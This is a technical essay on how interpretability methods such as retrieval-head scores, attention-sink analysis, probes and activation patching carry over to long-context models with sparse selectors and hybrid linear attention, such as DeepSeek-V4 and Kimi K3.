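The score could instead give a head credit when the entry it attends to contains the right token, but this could also reward heads that don't copy the sentence. The ten-word needle about Dolores Park would usually fit inside a single entry in a coarse layer. A head that attended to that entry throughout the answer would score 1.0, even if it passed on only the general topic. In a selecting layer, a head could earn credit for several words in a row by attending to one entry. To tell whether the head was copying, a researcher would have to check what it wrote into the residual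 stream, or switch it off and see whether the model could still copy the sentence.

The query-focused score needs less adjustment because it adds up the attention on a whole passage. The sum can include every entry that overlaps the passage, although entries at the edges will also cover some text outside it.

Induction is also harder to recognise. A previous-token head can still work inside the sliding window, so the state at "sat" can record that "cat" came before it. The layer then merges "sat" and its neighbours into one entry, and an induction head that finds this entry has to recover "sat" from the mixture. The layer weights each coordinate separately, which might make this possible by keeping different tokens in different coordinates. A short test in which "sat" is still in the window would not show whether the model has learned to do this.

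Merging causes these problems, not selection. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the selector picks individual tokens, so the copying score still applies. DeepSeek made that model by training V3.1-Terminus further, and the selector was the only change to the architecture. Computing the score for every head in both models would show whether the same heads still retrieve, though any difference could also come from the extra training.

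Selection should reduce the computation needed for tracing. At a million tokens, a head in one of V4-Flash's selecting layers has about half a billion links to merged entries, compared with 500 billion for an ordinary head. Restricting an analysis to the selected entries doesn't change the dilution, because the model has already removed the others, whereas pruning an ordinary model would change it. A researcher would still have to explain why the selector picks out those entries.

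### Kimi K3's fixed-size memory

*Kimi K3* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token window. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. According to SGLang, which develops software for running language models, the layers are arranged in 23 groups, each with three linear-attention layers followed by one full-attention layer, and the model ends with one more full-attention layer.

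A linear layer does not keep a key and a value for every token. Each head has a matrix *S*, called its state, which it updates at every token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with the same kind of layer, explains the update in words. In simplified form, it is

$$S'_t = \mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = S'_t + k_t\left(v_t - S_t'^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t .$$

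The head first scales down the old state, multiplying each row by its own number between 0 and 1. It then looks up the value stored under the new token's key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes the difference into the state. Finally, it uses the query to read the output from the updated state.

This kind of attention has no softmax over earlier tokens, so the definitions of attention dilution and attention sinks used for ordinary heads don't apply. A researcher can still expand the formula and calculate how much each earlier token contributed to an output, but the contributions can be negative and don't have to sum to one.

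A long prompt can also contain more than the state can store or retain. If a head's state has, say, 128 rows, it can store at most 128 associations without interference, whatever the prompt's length. Stored content can also fade. A row multiplied by 0.999 at every token keeps 37% of its content after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. To keep half for a million tokens, it would need an average multiplier of about 0.9999993. The multipliers depend on the input, so a model might learn to forget very little while it reads irrelevant text, but a short prompt would hardly test that ability.

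K3's 24 full-attention layers still store information about every token. SGLang puts the model's cache at 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used full attention. At 27 KB per token, a million tokens take about 27 GB. The full-attention layers are gated, which may remove their attention sinks, but the softmax still divides its weight among a million tokens.

K3 also has no explicit position encoding, as Rizwan and colleagues and SGLang note, so findings about RoPE extensions don't apply to it. In a full-attention layer, the same query and key get the same score at any distance, so rotation cannot make a head prefer "chair" to "France" far into a prompt. Information about order comes from the linear layers, where recent tokens have faded less than older ones.

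According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026, a little over three months after K3's. The new model keeps K3's 69 linear layers but replaces the 24 full-attention layers with gated layers that use DeepSeek's selector. Researchers would need to retest a retrieval head found in K3, because in K3.1 Pro it can attend only to what the selector keeps.

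### The residual stream changes as well

Both models also alter the residual stream, which matters for probes and activation patching. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several vectors per token side by side instead of one. If *X* holds these vectors for one token and *F* is the layer, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

*A* combines the vectors into the layer's input, *B* mixes them with one another, and *C* distributes the layer's output among them. The model computes all three partly from the token's current state. Patching only one vector would leave most of the old information in place, and a probe trained on one vector might miss a signal carried by another.

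In K3, a layer can attend over the outputs of earlier layers instead of receiving their running sum. Researchers who change the output of layer 20 then have to account for every later layer that reads it directly. These architectural changes affect short prompts as much as long ones, so researchers can adapt and test their tools on short text first.

### Attention sinks in models that mix two kinds of layer

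*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct measurements inside models of K3's general type, which mix full attention with linear attention or similar recurrent layers. It covers 12 public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 but not K3.

In ordinary transformers, the very large coordinates that accompany an attention sink persist through most of the middle layers, but in hybrids they peak just before a full-attention layer. Su and colleagues traced one such peak in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Layer 11 wrote the large coordinate at a token, the full-attention heads in layer 12 used that token as a sink, and layer 12 then wrote an opposite value that mostly cancelled the coordinate.

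Between peaks, the large coordinates are larger when more of a model's layers use full attention. In one family of 1.3-billion-parameter models, they averaged 18% of the smaller neighbouring peak when one layer in 12 used full attention, 27% when one in six did, and 78% when one in three did. Roughly one in four of K3's layers use full attention, the same proportion as in Qwen3.5, which showed both the peaks and the raised level between them.

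The peaks affect what the models can do. When Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero at the input to every full-attention layer, average accuracy over ten tasks in six small models fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. On the hardest of three needle tests it fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while on a test of everyday physical reasoning it fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. Setting four random coordinates to zero instead, which they tried in two of the models, made little difference.

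This is good evidence that full-attention layers in hybrids still rely on something like the familiar sink. Gating the full-attention output made the peaks much smaller but did not remove them. The usual way of finding sinks works less well in hybrids because the token with the largest coordinates changes more often from layer to layer. Su and colleagues instead identified the sink by its attention weight and then tracked its coordinates. A researcher who checked only a layer between two peaks could wrongly conclude that a hybrid had no sink.

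The main example in these experiments was two three-word sentences about summer and winter. Later text cannot change the first token's state in a hybrid either, so its peaks should be the same in a million-token prompt. The experiments don't show how much attention the token would receive in a prompt that long.

### Position without position encoding

In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) tested how hybrid models handle long inputs. They trained models of 376 million to one billion parameters on 4,000-token sequences, then on 32,000-token ones. The models combined full attention with either linear attention or sliding-window attention.

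Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers improved performance on long inputs in both designs, including inputs beyond the trained length. The sliding-window hybrids performed better on inputs beyond 4,000 tokens before the longer training, but the linear hybrids did better after it. Liu, He and Qiu attribute this to how each layer represents position, since the fading in a linear layer favours recent tokens even without an explicit position encoding.

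They then limited the linear layers to a sliding window and increased the attention scores in the full-attention layers as the prompt grew. Without further training, a model trained on sequences of 4,000 tokens scored 100% on a simple needle test at 64,000. This suggests that the original linear layers worked poorly once their state had accumulated more text than in training, and that attention in the full-attention layers had become too diluted. The reported experiment combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

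A model without RoPE can therefore still fail beyond its trained length. The cause could be an unfamiliar state in a linear layer, but not an unseen rotation angle. This should be less of a problem for K3 than for these small models, because Moonshot trained K3 for a million-token window. The longest test here is also only 6% of that window.

### Does retrieval reappear in the layers that remain?

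Hybrid models may still use the mechanisms found in earlier models, but in fewer layers. Linear-attention layers are poor at exact recall, so training is likely to concentrate retrieval in the few full-attention layers.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, studied three hybrid models from the RecurrentGemma and Jamba families. As this view predicts, switching off attention reduced retrieval to 0%, while keeping only 15% of the attention heads left it nearly perfect. They conclude that retrieval depends only on attention.

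*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) started from an ordinary transformer, Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers ranked its 512 heads by how much removing each one hurt retrieval, kept the top 20, and converted the other 492 into recurrent heads. In the resulting hybrid, 11 of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with five of the 492 recurrent ones. Important heads can therefore keep their role even when most of the other heads are replaced. But the researchers preserved these heads deliberately, so the result does not show what happens in a hybrid trained from scratch.

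Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) show in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that the linear layers do more than Michalak and Abreu concluded. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the model off after each layer in turn, retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a full-attention layer.

They then took two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the output of the three linear layers just before layer 19 from the first prompt into the second, only at the last token. The model answered the question from the first prompt 99% of the time, and layer 19's attention moved to the other pair. The linear layers had evidently determined which pair the full-attention layer attended to. In the indirect-object circuit, attention heads similarly influence where the name movers attend.

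Removing those linear layers instead cut layer 19's attention on the right pair from 83% to 6%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later full-attention layers recovered the value. In two smaller models without this backup, accuracy fell to 13% in one and zero in the other. Removing the first linear layer reduced accuracy to 5% or less in every model studied. This is weaker evidence about retrieval, because removing attention from the first block of three layers also ruined the 9-billion-parameter model's ability to predict ordinary text.

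This division of labour may be common. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-building layers in IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids with those from Qwen3.5, without changing either model's weights, and retrieval accuracy reached 92 to 94%. In larger Qwen3.5 models, several groups of linear layers build the query, and each group steers the next full-attention layer.

This division is fairly encouraging for long prompts. The answer began with "The value of mango is", so the linear layers had to carry "mango" across only a couple of tokens. They could do the same at the end of a million-token prompt if the model restates the key before answering. The full-attention layer would then have to do the hard part, which is finding one pair among many. If the question came before the document and the model never restated it, the linear state would have to preserve it across the whole document.

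Retrieval could also reappear in the selector. *IndexCache* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trains the selector in its earlier design. The selector first learns to imitate the combined attention of the layer's ordinary heads while the rest of the model is frozen. The whole model then trains with the selector keeping 2,048 tokens. The selector therefore starts out favoring the tokens those heads attended to, but because it imitates their combined attention, it could still miss a token that mattered to only one head.

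*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) shows what such a selector picked in one layer during a needle test. Apart from recent text, it concentrated on the task description near the start and on the line containing the needle, about 1,000 tokens in. Within that line, it favoured the key and the value. This resembles a retrieval head, but the selection applies to the whole layer and, in this design, to the next layer as well. The test shows that the selector found the needle, but not which heads then copied it.

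The evidence favours the view that these models still perform retrieval. It is much less clear that they still use the old circuit, because a linear layer may now build the query and a selector may choose the candidates.

### What outsiders can infer about closed models

OpenAI and Google have published the attention designs of their open-weight models. According to Liu, He and Qiu, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 both mix full attention with sliding windows, and gpt-oss uses a window of 128 tokens. Neither model is its developer's leading long-context product, and a company may use a different design in the models it sells. Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention heads and MLPs, but it is older than the Claude models tested at a million tokens. This evidence doesn't establish how GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models attend to a long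 prompt.

Benchmark scores don't reveal how a closed model's attention works either. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million-token window. V4-Pro uses merged entries and a selector, so a high score at that length is no evidence that a closed model uses ordinary retrieval heads. Closed developers face the same costs as open ones, so their models probably don't use full attention in every layer, but the open models differ in what they use instead.

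Findings that depend on fewer details of attention are safer to apply. Later tokens cannot change earlier states in DeepSeek-V4 or K3 either, so a probe that recognises a harmful request at the start of a prompt should keep working in these models if it pools its scores well. To apply a claim that a particular head retrieves the request, researchers would also need to know which layers can reach the request, whether those layers store its tokens separately, and whether a selector can discard it before the head reads it.
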